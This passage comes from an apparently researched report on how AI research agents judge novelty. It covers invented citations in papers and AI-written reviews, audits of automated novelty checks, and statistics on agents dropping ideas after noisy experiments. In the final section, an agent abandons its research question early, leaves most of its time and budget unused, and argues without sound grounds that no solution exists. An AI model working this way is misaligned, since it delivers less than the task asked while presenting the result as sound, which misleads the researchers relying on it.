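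| Biswas and colleagues | GPT-5 with search and self-criticism | 1,356 references in 100 reviews | 0% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since a model can name a real paper and still get its address wrong.

### Invented references in published papers

Some of these references end up in the literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. By August 2025, the share of references matching no known work had risen above its level before chatbots by amounts ranging from 0.2 percentage points in biology preprints to 1.9 in social science working papers. They estimate that about 147,000 invented references entered the four collections they studied in 2025. Peer review removed few unmatched references. When biology preprints containing them later appeared in journals, 85% were still there.

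Invented references also appear in papers at leading AI conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 that the company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of the papers it scanned. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with invented references at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. Conferences have begun to reject papers for this reason. ICLR rejected every 2026 submission with a confirmed invented reference, and ACL rejected papers that had already passed peer review.

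Checkers also mistake real references for invented ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and could confirm only 30 as invented. ICLR's software flagged real papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. An agent that dismisses a reference because an automatic search can't find it may therefore overlook real prior art.

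All these audits count invented citations for claims an author has already decided to make. They don't measure how often an agent drops an idea because of invented prior work. But the first problem could contribute to the second. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that apparently don't exist and are listed only because other papers cite them. An agent that checks its memory against such an entry could wrongly take it as confirmation that somebody has published the idea.

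### From a wrong reference to a wrong verdict

To measure how often models wrongly say "already done", a test needs ideas that are known to be new. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. The papers had appeared after the models were trained, and Zyskind kept them out of the models' search results. For each question, six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic gave an ordinary answer to a researcher asking whether anyone had studied it and, separately, a forced yes or no with a probability.

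GPT-6 Astra's forced answers were right for 98% of the questions, but only 8% of its ordinary answers plainly said that the question was open. The gaps for the other five systems were smaller, but still at least 30 percentage points. The ordinary answers usually acknowledged that the question was open, but described earlier work as having done most of the study. They rarely said outright that someone had already done all of it.

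For example, GPT-6 Sol's answer to one open question was "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." When it was asked separately, its answer was no, with a 30% probability that an earlier study existed. In the earlier worked example, an agent rewarded only for novelty should run the trial if that probability is below 37.5%. An agent using the 30% estimate would therefore run the trial, while one using only the quoted sentence would probably stop.

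In a second test, all six systems received the same papers and had to answer whether each question had already been studied. They wrongly said yes for 8% of the new questions. This is the closest available estimate of how often a strong model falsely concludes that an idea has been done, but it comes from 40 questions in one field. There seems to be no comparable figure for models that answer from memory alone.

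Most of the errors Zyskind found concerned real papers. In their ordinary answers, the models claimed 43 times that a cited paper nearly or fully answered one of the new questions, and 34 of these claims were wrong. The questions were chosen because nobody had answered them, so the error rate would be lower in everyday use. When the models checked the same papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34 false claims.

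Memory contributed to the problem even when the models were given other papers. Zyskind replaced the paper closest to an open question with one that shared only its topic. The share of hedged answers fell by 47 percentage points among models that didn't remember the original paper, compared with 14 points among those that did. Of the answers that named the missing paper from memory, 81% were hedged, compared with 17% of other answers. Removing a misleading paper from an agent's reading list may therefore not be enough to eliminate its influence.

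It is less clear whether hedging makes anyone drop an idea. Zyskind had other AI models read the answers and decide whether to pursue the project. The models almost never recommended dropping it, but they advised explaining what was new 84% of the time after a hedged answer, compared with 23% after a clear one. They considered only one project at a time, however. An agent choosing ten ideas out of a hundred must reject most of them, so it could easily exclude an idea because it was described as "partly done".

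Better models may not solve this problem, because across 22 models that read identical papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgments and their ordinary answers. Zyskind tested a simple fix, building each answer from a template that began with the model's forced judgment and then used its separate checks of the papers. With this template, the share of Astra's answers that clearly called a new question open rose from 8% to 95%.

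Forced judgments can also be unstable. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) had six models compare pairs of ideas from memory. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated paper that reviewers had praised as original, and the other from an older language model. When the prompt said that conference reviewers had found exactly one of the two novel, GPT-5.4 usually picked the human idea. Without that statement, it did so less than half the time, and its verdict changed on 56% of the pairs. The models were judging originality, so preferring the other idea doesn't mean they thought the human one had already been published. Still, rewording one sentence of the prompt could change which ideas an agent keeps.

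Models also make the opposite error. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that AI judges consistently rated AI-written research questions as highly novel, while human experts disagreed. One reason may be that a judge reading only the proposal can't tell which claims anyone has checked. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a judge that treated a proposal's citations as evidence against its novelty and preferred bolder proposals from a system that had no tools for checking the literature. The proposals with citations won only 3 of 22 decided comparisons on novelty, but 9 of 22 once a judge could see relevant earlier papers. An agent that cites the closest earlier work may therefore look less original than one that doesn't know about it.

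### Novelty objections in AI-written reviews

Mistaking new work for work already done is especially harmful when a language model is used for peer review, because the error can get a finished paper rejected. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) cites an analysis by Pangram Labs that classified about 21% of the reviews at one ICLR conference as entirely AI-generated.

No study appears to have counted how often such reviews deny a paper's novelty by citing work that doesn't exist or doesn't contain the idea. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes close with a test set for detecting false statements in reviews. It counts a statement as false if the submitted paper contradicts or doesn't support it. That works for a claim that the authors left out an experiment, but the submission alone can't show whether somebody else published the idea first. *PRISM*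 (2026) describes a more suitable method, which extracts each statement about novelty from a review, searches for earlier papers and asks a model whether they support the statement. The method uses only the earlier papers' titles and abstracts, so it could miss differences that appear only in the full text.

Biswas and colleagues found no invented papers among 1,356 references in the AAAI-26 AI reviews, so the true rate in that system is probably below about 0.2%, if the errors are independent. But they checked only whether the papers existed, not whether they said what the reviews claimed. In written feedback, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly, which could mean that they dismissed new ideas or praised old ones.

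### Training cutoffs

The version of GPT-5 that reviewed for AAAI-26 had a training cutoff of 30 September 2024, and the review process began in August 2025. Without web search, it would have missed at least ten months of papers. The organisers also told it to disregard preprints, so it probably missed some of the newest work even with search.

A training cutoff mainly makes old ideas look new, but it can also cause false "tried" beliefs. If a method failed in 2023 and someone fixed it in 2025, a model trained in 2024 remembers only the failure. Models may also invent papers when asked for recent ones. In Naser's audit, 74% of references were invented when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work, compared with 55% for "seminal and foundational" work. Both figures are above the audit's overall average of 42%, so the size of the gap is doubtful, but all ten models did worse on recent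 work.

### What looking up a paper can fix

Software can check whether a source exists. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses and let them correct their answers. The share of addresses that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the model has to act on the warnings. The much smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, through as many as 14 rounds of correction.

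Agreement between models is another sign that a paper exists. When at least three of Naser's models gave the same reference, it was real 96% of the time. But the models could still all be wrong about what the paper contains.

Zhao and colleagues believe that real references that don't support the claims attached to them are more common than invented references and much harder to detect. To find such an error, an agent has to compare its idea with the paper part by part, including the method, the setting and what the experiment measured. Zyskind's models did this fairly well when checking a paper was their only task. Retrieval can also introduce errors. One of Sternlicht and colleagues' judges correctly called a combination of two concepts new, then dismissed it after reading a separate paper on each concept.

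## Audits of the novelty checks in automated research systems

AI Scientist v1, a system that takes ideas all the way to finished papers, runs its novelty check in four steps.

1. A language model reads the proposed idea and writes a search query.
2. The Semantic Scholar database returns up to ten papers with their abstracts.
3. The model reads the abstracts, then either searches again or gives a verdict. It can search up to ten times.
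4. If the verdict is that the idea is not new, the system discards it.

Small differences in this routine can change whether an idea is accepted. AI Scientist v1 treats an idea as old if it reaches the tenth round without a verdict. CoI-Agent, which builds ideas from chains of related papers, accepts an idea if its search returns nothing. It rejects only ideas that are almost identical to an existing paper, and then writes a new version that avoids that paper. Si, Yang and Hashimoto's study comparing AI-written ideas with human ones used a routine that checks each idea against the closest papers one at a time and rejects it if any of them matches.

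### Disguised papers and later discoveries

Liu and colleagues tested seven novelty checks on AI research, along with their own check, ClaimNov. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge in every check that needs a language model, and replaced internet searches with a fixed pool of papers. Differences in the checks' results should therefore come mostly from their design.

The old ideas came from 100 ICML 2026 papers that appeared after Sonnet's training. Sonnet rewrote each paper as four new proposals, each disguised to a different degree. The mildest version only changed "we did" to "we propose", while the most extreme started from a different problem and left the method unnamed. Each proposal came with a pool of up to 20 papers that included the original. Five of the 100 papers had no usable pool, which left 380 disguised proposals.

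To collect new ideas, Liu and colleagues had Sonnet generate 3,000 proposals from the abstracts of 30 recent papers. Claude Opus 4.6 then listed each proposal's contributions and looked for them in papers from before and after March 2026. The team kept 400 proposals for which Opus found at least one contribution in the later papers and none in the earlier ones. An agent that drops one of these proposals gives up an idea that researchers soon published, at least in part.

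| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Still rejected without the original (of 380) | New ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si, Yang and Hashimoto | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

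The two checks with no false alarms are not useful examples to follow. AutoResearchClaw compares words without a language model, so it caught only the mildest disguises. ScholarEval rejected nothing under the rule that Liu and colleagues gave it.

The rates for ResearchAgent and AI-Scientist-v2 depend on rejection rules that Liu and colleagues added, because neither system rejects ideas in this way. ResearchAgent uses its originality rating to guide revisions, and AI-Scientist-v2 leaves the choice of idea to a person. The 39.2% is therefore an estimate of how AI-Scientist-v2's judgment would perform as a filter, and does not measure how many good ideas the system has dropped. AI Scientist v1, CoI-Agent and the Si check do reject ideas under their own rules.

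The middle column shows results from the second run, which left out the original paper, so a check should accept each proposal. The Si check still rejected 359 of the 380 proposals, so its perfect score on disguised papers is almost meaningless.

AI Scientist v1 did much better on this test, accepting 289 of the proposals once the original paper was removed. But it had named the original in only 292 of its 380 correct rejections, even though it could list up to three papers. Naming the wrong paper does extra damage in a system that rewrites rejected ideas, because the new version will be changed to differ from a paper that never contained the idea.

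The Si check rejects an idea if it matches any one of five papers, which may explain many of its false alarms. The judge compares the idea with each paper separately, so it has five chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly reported a match 10% of the time and its errors were independent, the check would reject 41% of new ideas. An error rate of 47% per paper would produce the 96% rejection rate that Liu and colleagues found.

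### Judging one claim at a time

A novelty check that gives one verdict on a whole proposal can't flag one unoriginal part without rejecting the rest. ClaimNov breaks the proposal into its main contributions, usually two or three, and labels each as a problem, a method, a resource or a result. For each contribution, it finds the most similar contributions of the same type in earlier papers. A small model rates how fully each earlier contribution covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered). A stronger model then reads all the ratings and the papers' abstracts and decides whether any single paper already solves the same core problem in the same way.

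ClaimNov also calculates a novelty score. It converts each rating ℓ to (ℓ − 1)/4 and takes a weighted average in which the closest match has weight 1, the next ½, then ¼, and so on. Suppose a contribution has three matches with ratings of 4, 3 and 3. Its coverage is

(0.75 + ½ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.5) / (1 + ½ + ¼) ≈ 0.64,

so its novelty is about 0.36. The score is a rough guide at best. When reviewers had praised one contribution of a paper as new, it ranked that contribution above the paper's others only 59% of the time. The final judge sees the individual ratings and not the score.

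One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a paper on designing molecules and planning how to make them. A reviewer had complained that its method already appeared in earlier work. ClaimNov rated the earlier paper 3 out of 5 for how much of the method it covered, but accepted the proposal because no single paper combined all of the proposal's parts. The conference had reached a similar conclusion and selected the molecule-design paper as a spotlight.

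The ratings seem to keep false alarms low. When the same judge read the eight most similar abstracts without them, it rejected 11.8% of new ideas instead of 1.5%. This is plausible, since reading several abstracts on one topic can easily make an idea look familiar. Two weaker judges from other companies also raised fewer false alarms when they had the ratings, though they caught fewer disguised papers.

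Splitting the proposal into claims is not enough. When Liu and colleagues tried a version of ClaimNov that rejected a proposal if any one earlier paper seemed to contain its central claim, false alarms rose to 56.8%. They also built a simpler claim-based check, modelled on OpenNovelty. It rejected 11.5% of new ideas when it required every claim to be old, and 55.8% when it required only one. In these tests, the rule for combining the answers made more difference than the quality of any single comparison.

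Liu and colleagues tested how novelty checks handle partly old proposals by adding a contribution from an existing paper to each of 100 new ideas. ClaimNov accepted 91 of the resulting proposals, CoI-Agent 76, AI Scientist v1 18, and the Si check none.

They also tested 160 proposals based on real conference submissions in which a reviewer had said that one contribution was not new. AI Scientist v1 rejected 53% of the proposals whose submissions the conference had accepted, but only 40% of those whose submissions it had turned down. ClaimNov rejected 3% of each group. The reviewers' complaints are an imperfect standard, since annotators who examined 100 such disputes found that only 59 were really about novelty.

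### How far to trust the false alarm rates

A language model labeled the 400 ideas as new. Human annotators compared 45 of them with the earlier papers and agreed that 28 were new. With an adjustment for how Liu and colleagues chose the sample, this suggests that only about 60% of the 400 were new. Some of the rejections counted as false alarms were therefore correct.

The measured rate at which AI Scientist v1 rejects new ideas falls when the labels are stricter. It rejected 43% of the ideas that GPT-5 also judged to be new, and 39% after Liu and colleagues removed the ideas that Opus had called old in a separate pass. It rejected 11 of the 28 ideas that people confirmed as new (39%). The true figure in this setting is probably closer to 40% than to 52%. Stricter labels barely lower the rate for the Si check, which rejected 24 of the same 28 ideas (86%).

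ClaimNov did worse in the human audit than in the main results. Annotators judged 17 of the 45 ideas to be old. ClaimNov rejected none of these, CoI-Agent rejected two, and AI Scientist v1 rejected 11. Opus had also matched many of the 3,000 generated ideas to an earlier paper that seemed to do the same thing. Liu and colleagues tested 407 of these matched ideas. ClaimNov rejected 18% of them, while the judge that read abstracts without ratings rejected 55%. Annotators agreed that nine of a sample of 15 were old. A version of ClaimNov caught one of those nine, and the judge without ratings caught seven.

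ClaimNov is therefore very good at recognising disguised copies, but it may miss most of the old ideas that a model reinvents by accident. Its false alarm rate could be low partly because it rarely rejects anything other than a copy.

The fixed pools also made the task easier, because a check hardly needs to search when the original is among 20 papers. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools to about 200 papers, ClaimNov caught 28 of the 40 hardest disguises, down from 35. A search of the whole literature might never find the original. All the papers were about AI and in English, and Sonnet both wrote and judged the proposals, which could have biased the results.

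The new ideas may also be unrepresentative. Many were probably natural next steps close to existing papers, since researchers published parts of them within months. More unusual ideas might be easier to recognise as new.

Nobody has properly studied how rejection affects an agent's later ideas. In a pilot with 40 ideas, Liu and colleagues let the agent revise after each rejection. ClaimNov rejected only three first drafts and CoI-Agent only one, too few to tell whether the revised ideas were better or merely safer.

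### How many rejections are mistakes

A false alarm rate of 51.8% does not mean that 51.8% of rejections are wrong. That share also depends on how many of the agent's ideas are old to begin with. If a fraction b of ideas are old, and the check rejects a fraction d of old ideas and f of new ones, then the share of its rejections that are wrong is

(1 − b)f / ((1 − b)f + bd).

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are old. Assume that AI Scientist v1 rejects all 100, since it caught every disguised paper. It also rejects 51.8% of the 900 new ideas, or about 466, so 82% of its 566 rejections are mistakes. If 500 of the 1,000 ideas are old, it rejects those 500 and about 259 new ones, and 34% of its rejections are mistakes.

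| Share of rejections that are wrong | 10% of ideas old | 24% old | 50% old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si, Yang and Hashimoto | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 82% | 62% | 34% |
| CoI-Agent | 26% | 11% | 4% |
| ClaimNov | 12% | 5% | 2% |

With a false alarm rate of 40%, AI Scientist v1's row becomes 78%, 56% and 29%. Most of its rejections would still be wrong unless well over a quarter of the ideas were old.

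The middle column is probably the most realistic. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) found in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* that 24% of 50 AI-written research documents copied or borrowed heavily from existing papers. In Liu and colleagues' data, Opus matched 28% of the 3,000 generated ideas to an earlier paper, although the annotators' disagreements suggest that this figure is too high.

Whether such a check is worth using also depends on the share of ideas that are old. In the earlier worked example, a trial of a new idea is worth 0.6c on average, and an agent rewarded only for novelty loses c when it repeats published work. With those values, if the agent has the resources to try every idea, AI Scientist v1's check helps only when more than about 24% of ideas are old. If the agent can run only a few trials and can easily think of more ideas, a false alarm does less harm, because the next idea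 may be just as good.

In one respect, the table makes all the checks look better than they are, because it assumes that they catch accidental repeats as reliably as disguised copies. If 24% of ideas are old and ClaimNov catches only 18% of those, about 21% of the ideas it accepts are still old, so the check barely improves the selection.

### Old ideas that pass as new

Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that each of 50 documents was plagiarised and to look for its source. Most of the documents came from the system that Si, Yang and Hashimoto built, and ten were papers that the makers of AI Scientist v1 had presented as examples. The experts found that 18 documents closely matched existing methods or combined large parts of two or three papers. The researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed 12 of these cases, or 24% of all the documents. In most of the other six cases, they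 could not be reached.

One proposal suggested measuring a language model's uncertainty by building a "resonance graph" of its answers. An earlier paper had used the same steps but called the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix". Reviewers in the original study had not noticed, probably because they were judging the proposal's quality rather than searching for a source.

Experts who expect plagiarism may overestimate it. The researchers who wrote the source papers lowered four of the similarity scores by at least two points on the five-point scale, and the 24% figure includes those corrections. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources.

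Both systems had novelty checks, and these documents had passed them. The confirmed cases included three of the ten AI Scientist v1 papers. The Si check removed only about 1% of proposals in its original use but rejected 96% of new ideas in the later audit.

Gupta and Pruthi then ran a controlled test of where such checks fail. They used GPT-4o to disguise 480 papers as new proposals. When GPT-4o was given a disguised proposal alongside its source, it recognised the copy 89% of the time. When it had to find the source first, the rate fell to 68.5%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 88.8% to 51.3%. Most of the misses therefore came from the search rather than the comparison. Current models would probably do better than these 2024 ones, but they still couldn't recognise a copy if the search didn't return its source.

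Other studies suggest that models overrate novelty even when they have the relevant papers. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built the RINoBench benchmark from 1,381 conference submissions and their reviewers' novelty scores. Seven models read each idea with its related work and rated it from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative). The test set contained 15 ideas with a score of 1, and no model rated any of them 1.

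The models' explanations were much better than their scores. GPT-5 mentioned about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known, but still usually gave a 3 or a 4. It also failed to identify any of the 34 most innovative ideas. This looks more like a bias toward middle scores than general leniency.

Sinhahajari and colleagues found a clearer bias in favor of AI-written work. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions reconstructed from 746 papers. Models read the background papers and wrote five questions, and judges compared these with the question the human authors had pursued.

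In 50 of these comparisons, two experts also judged which question was less obvious, without knowing where each came from. One expert chose the human authors' question 78% of the time and the other 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose GPT-5.5's best question 82% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 52% of the time. The experts agreed on only 60% of the cases, so the right answer is somewhat uncertain, but both leaned in the opposite direction from the models.

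The experts complained that many AI-written questions were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. But when Sinhahajari and colleagues measured text similarity, the human authors' questions were closer to those papers than any model's. A filter that rejected questions for resembling the background papers would therefore have rejected more of the questions that the experts preferred.

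### How a check can be both too strict and too lenient

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measure different things. Liu and colleagues check whether an earlier paper already contains the idea, while RQ-Bench tests whether a question is obvious. An idea can be unpublished and still be a trivial variation on known work. A judge that overrates the novelty of trivial variations can also mistake a related paper for one that contains the same idea.

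The judge's verdict also depends on which papers the search returns. Even a strict judge will accept a copied idea as new if the search misses the source. When the search returns many papers closely related to a new idea, the judge has many chances to mistake one for a match. The first problem mostly affected Gupta and Pruthi's documents, and the second affected the new ideas in Liu and colleagues' audit.

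Sternlicht and colleagues found that retrieved papers can cause the same judge both to reject new ideas and to rate ordinary ones as new. When they gave GPT-5.4 five related abstracts for each idea, 22 of its correct verdicts became wrong. They examined ten of these in detail. In some, the model rejected a new combination because separate papers contained its parts. In others, it had correctly rated an idea as ordinary without the abstracts, but rated it as new with them because none of the five covered the whole idea.

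The same scores can lead to opposite verdicts depending on the cut-off. If a judge gives almost every idea a 3 or a 4, a cut-off that excludes scores of 3 or lower will reject many new ideas, and one that excludes only scores of 1 will accept nearly all the old ones. ScholarEval rejected nothing under its default rule. With the best cut-off Liu and colleagues found, it rejected 359 of the 380 disguised papers, but also 29.5% of new ideas.

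Changing the judge model can have an even larger effect. Sternlicht and colleagues ran AI Scientist's search-and-judge check on ideas whose originality reviewers had praised, mixed with an equal number of simple AI-written ideas. Their published scores imply that the check wrongly rejected about 10% of the praised ideas with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and about 85% with GPT-5.4. It accepted about a third of the AI-written ideas with Opus and almost none with GPT-5.4. The judges had to decide whether an idea was original enough for a leading conference, so these rejections are not strictly false alarms. But if changing the model can change the rate this much, the 51.8% that the later audit found for AI Scientist v1 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge may not hold for the system in general.

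More effort doesn't reliably improve novelty checks. Sternlicht and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than Opus 4.6, search the literature without limit. It cost ten times as much as Opus 4.6 reading five abstracts and scored 11 points lower out of 100. Two purpose-built novelty checks, including AI Scientist's, also did worse than a simple prompt without search.

Even the choice of cloud provider can change a judge's results. When Liu and colleagues sent the same prompts to the same version of Sonnet through a different provider, the judge that read abstracts without ratings raised 27 false alarms on 150 ideas instead of 13. ClaimNov's results were more stable. Repeating its final step changed at most four of 474 verdicts, and rewording its question left false alarms at six to eight out of 400. Asking a narrow question about specific papers may give more stable answers than asking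 whether an idea is novel.

The Si check originally removed 1% of proposals but rejected 96% of new ideas in the audit, and several of these causes probably contributed to the difference. The original used an older judge and searched Semantic Scholar, while the audit used Sonnet 4.6 and a pool of papers chosen for closeness to the topic. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time to see which matters most.

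### Presuming that an idea is old, or limiting the claim

A designer who can't eliminate both errors has to choose which one to risk. Presuming that the central claim is already known, as in *pAI/MSc*, should catch more repeats, but it also encourages the judge to report matches that don't exist.

The presumption is easier to defend in that system than elsewhere, because a person supplies the hypothesis and *pAI/MSc* explicitly leaves final responsibility for novelty with people. If the system wrongly grades a claim as known, the person who proposed it will probably notice and can overrule the grade. When an agent chooses among its own ideas overnight, no person is there to correct the error.

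Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *OmniScientist*, describe a system that needs less supervision. Given a dataset, a subject and a property to investigate, it chooses what to study. Ordinary program code, rather than a language model, controls when the system moves from one stage to the next. An idea reaches the experiment stage only after a check of its novelty evidence and of whether an experiment could prove it wrong. This prevents an agent from skipping the literature search or forgetting to record its findings. But code can't verify that the agent has understood the papers. All 36 demonstration runs produced a finished paper, so the check doesn't block everything, but that result doesn't show how many good ideas it rejected.

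Instead of presuming that ideas are old, a system can limit what the agent may claim after a search. If the agent has read 50 abstracts, it can report that none of them contains the idea, but not that the idea is new. Suppose that 24% of ideas are old and that the search and judge together catch 68.5% of them, as GPT-4o did in Gupta and Pruthi's test. If they never flag a new idea as old, finding no match lowers the chance that the idea is old to about 9%. That is too high for the agent to announce a discovery, but far below the 37.5% at which an agent rewarded only for novelty should drop the idea in the earlier example.

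The same restraint can apply to rejections. Before dropping an idea, a system could require the judge to name the paper that contains it and check that paper. If the judge can't name one, the idea would stay on the list as unconfirmed.

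## Run records of agents that drop ideas after their own experiments

A novelty check rejects an idea before the agent has tested it, but an agent can also drop an idea after its own experiment. The log entry for that experiment then becomes prior art for the agent's later decisions. If the result was a false negative, the log contains a false "tried" belief, and the agent has little reason to question a result it produced itself.

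### The August speedrun study

Prime Intellect's August 2026 study is one of the largest public records of agents dropping ideas after their own experiments. The company gave 18 models the nanoGPT contest's baseline recipe, which needs 3,290 training steps to reach the target loss, and let them try to improve it without internet access. The longest of the 153 runs lasted about eight days. Human contestants had already cut the number of steps to 2,600. The agents knew that a better method existed but not what it was.

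Claude Fable 5 did best with 2,726 steps, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 2,920. GPT-5.5 did worse, with 3,234. Prime Intellect attributes the gap mainly to how the models ran and interpreted their experiments, because almost all of them found the same winning ideas.

The weaker models gave up on families of ideas after one seed or a crash. One of them, Grok 4.5, twice dropped row normalization, which rescales each row of a matrix separately, because of scaling bugs in its own code. The stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds, and ran eight only when they judged it worthwhile based on their estimate of the noise. They also retried old failures when the rest of the recipe had changed. Opus 5 did this with β2, a setting that controls how long past gradients affect an optimizer's updates, and the new value gave it a new record. When single changes stopped helping Fable 5, it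 began testing pairs of changes that each made the result worse alone but improved it together.

The old result on β2 may have been correct for the old recipe, but a correct negative result can become a false "tried" belief if the agent applies it to a new recipe without retesting the idea there. Positive results can also go out of date. For example, Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new normalization made them useless.

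Prime Intellect considers retesting one of the main reasons the stronger models succeeded, but this is its interpretation of the logs. It did not run the same model with and without an instruction to retest, and a model that retests more may also write better code. The ten-step difference between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 could easily be luck, because two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, and the company continued only the most promising run of each model. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 is hard to explain by luck, since it was already 224 steps after 24 hours.

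### Why one seed misleads

Suppose a new recipe is better than the baseline by δ, and that changing the random seed moves the result of a run by a standard deviation of σ. If the agent runs each recipe on n seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). With normally distributed noise, the better recipe looks worse with probability

Φ(−(δ/σ)√(n/2)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

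| True gain | 1 seed each | 3 seeds each | 8 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 36% | 27% | 16% |
| One standard deviation | 24% | 11% | 2% |
| Two standard deviations | 8% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

A bad result on one seed is therefore weak evidence that an idea doesn't work. If 10% of ideas bring a gain of one standard deviation and the rest do nothing, an idea that looks worse on one seed has a 5% chance of being good. If it looks worse on average over three seeds, the chance is 2.4%, and over eight it is 0.5%. An agent that writes only "failed" in all three cases doesn't record how strong the evidence was.

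The noise in the speedrun is large enough for this to matter. To claim a record, an agent had to beat the target loss by an average of 0.00141 over eight runs, which Prime Intellect says would happen by luck about once in a thousand attempts. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 per run. In one test, Kimi K3 changed some coefficients in Muon, the baseline optimizer, and got a loss 0.0021 higher than with the standard ones. If it compared single runs with different seeds, noise alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

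Weaker models also discarded small gains that individually fell below their threshold for keeping a change. If an agent keeps a change only when it appears to help by at least one standard deviation, it rejects a true gain of exactly that size half the time, however many seeds it runs. More seeds make the measurement more precise but don't correct the threshold.

An agent can reduce the error with less compute than it takes to run eight seeds of everything. It can measure the baseline once on many seeds, which lowers the error rate for a gain of one standard deviation from 24% to 16% with a single run of the new recipe. It can also run both recipes on the same seed. In 42 of the speedrun runs, the agents found that repeating a recipe on the same seed still changes the loss slightly, because GPUs are not fully deterministic. This noise is much smaller than the noise between seeds. If it were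 a quarter as large and the gain were the same on every seed, a comparison on one shared seed would be wrong only 0.2% of the time. Real gains vary between seeds, so the benefit is smaller in practice.

Noise also leads an agent to accept useless changes, since a change that does nothing looks better half the time. This mistake is easier to correct than rejecting a useful change, because the agent keeps running the changes it accepts.

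More seeds don't help an agent that draws too broad a conclusion. Suppose one of four variants in a family helps by one standard deviation and the other three hurt by the same amount. An agent that tests one variant at random and drops the whole family if it looks worse will drop the family 63% of the time with one seed. With eight seeds, this rises to 74%, because the agent identifies bad variants more reliably but still drops the good one along with them.

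### Failures that more seeds cannot fix

Bugs can make every seed fail. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to working with research agents, gives the rule "An experiment crash is a bug, not a bad idea." In its example, an experiment ran out of memory and the agent concluded that the method "doesn't scale". The agent later found that the code was building a large, unnecessary matrix. Without the matrix, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.

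Kimi K3 similarly dropped SOAP after testing it in the August speedrun. Its first run ended at a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for recipes based on Muon. It reproduced the problem on a small artificial task and found that the optimizer's adjustments were almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the error. The cause was a running average that the optimizer needed to rebuild whenever it changed coordinates. Repairing this lowered the loss to 3.57, but Kimi K3 still rejected SOAP. The repaired run is a much better reason to reject it than the original failure, but the result applies only to that recipe. In the May experiment, the agents' best recipes had used SOAP on part of the network.

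DeepSeek V4 Pro investigated another optimizer, PSGD, only in small simulations. Its first target was mathematically impossible, and a later version erased the quantity it was trying to measure. One of the remaining rules then crashed, two never ran, and the model lowered PSGD's priority. Prime Intellect presents this as good judgment because the model avoided an expensive training run. That may be right as a decision about resources, but the simulations never tested PSGD fairly, so a log entry saying that it had failed would be false.

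Bugs that let an experiment finish normally are the hardest to notice. In the main version of the nanoGPT speedrun, which rewards short training time, compiled code silently ignored the window_size setting. Human contestants missed this for months, until Station's agents found it. Anyone who varied the setting during that time would have seen no effect, and running more seeds would only have made them more confident that it didn't matter. The contest's public history contains only successful entries, so it doesn't show whether anyone drew that conclusion. A simple safeguard is to set a value to something absurd and check that the result changes.

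Agents can also miss a true finding because they barely tested it. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published results, classifies such failures. In some, the agent writes unsound code or leaves out a critical control condition. In others, it tries only a handful of samples, or writes the experiment but never runs it.

### Giving up early on open-ended questions

In the speedrun, the agent can measure its progress with a single number. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, tested agents on questions without such a number. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each, and $3,000 to spend on the model. The unpublished papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

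One research question was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model expects. The agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It spent the rest of the project on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, described the argument as "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent's own AI reviewer made nearly the same objection, that six hand-designed statistics could not prove that no detector could exist. The agent mostly responded to reviews by adding caveats, and finished with 59% of its model budget unspent.

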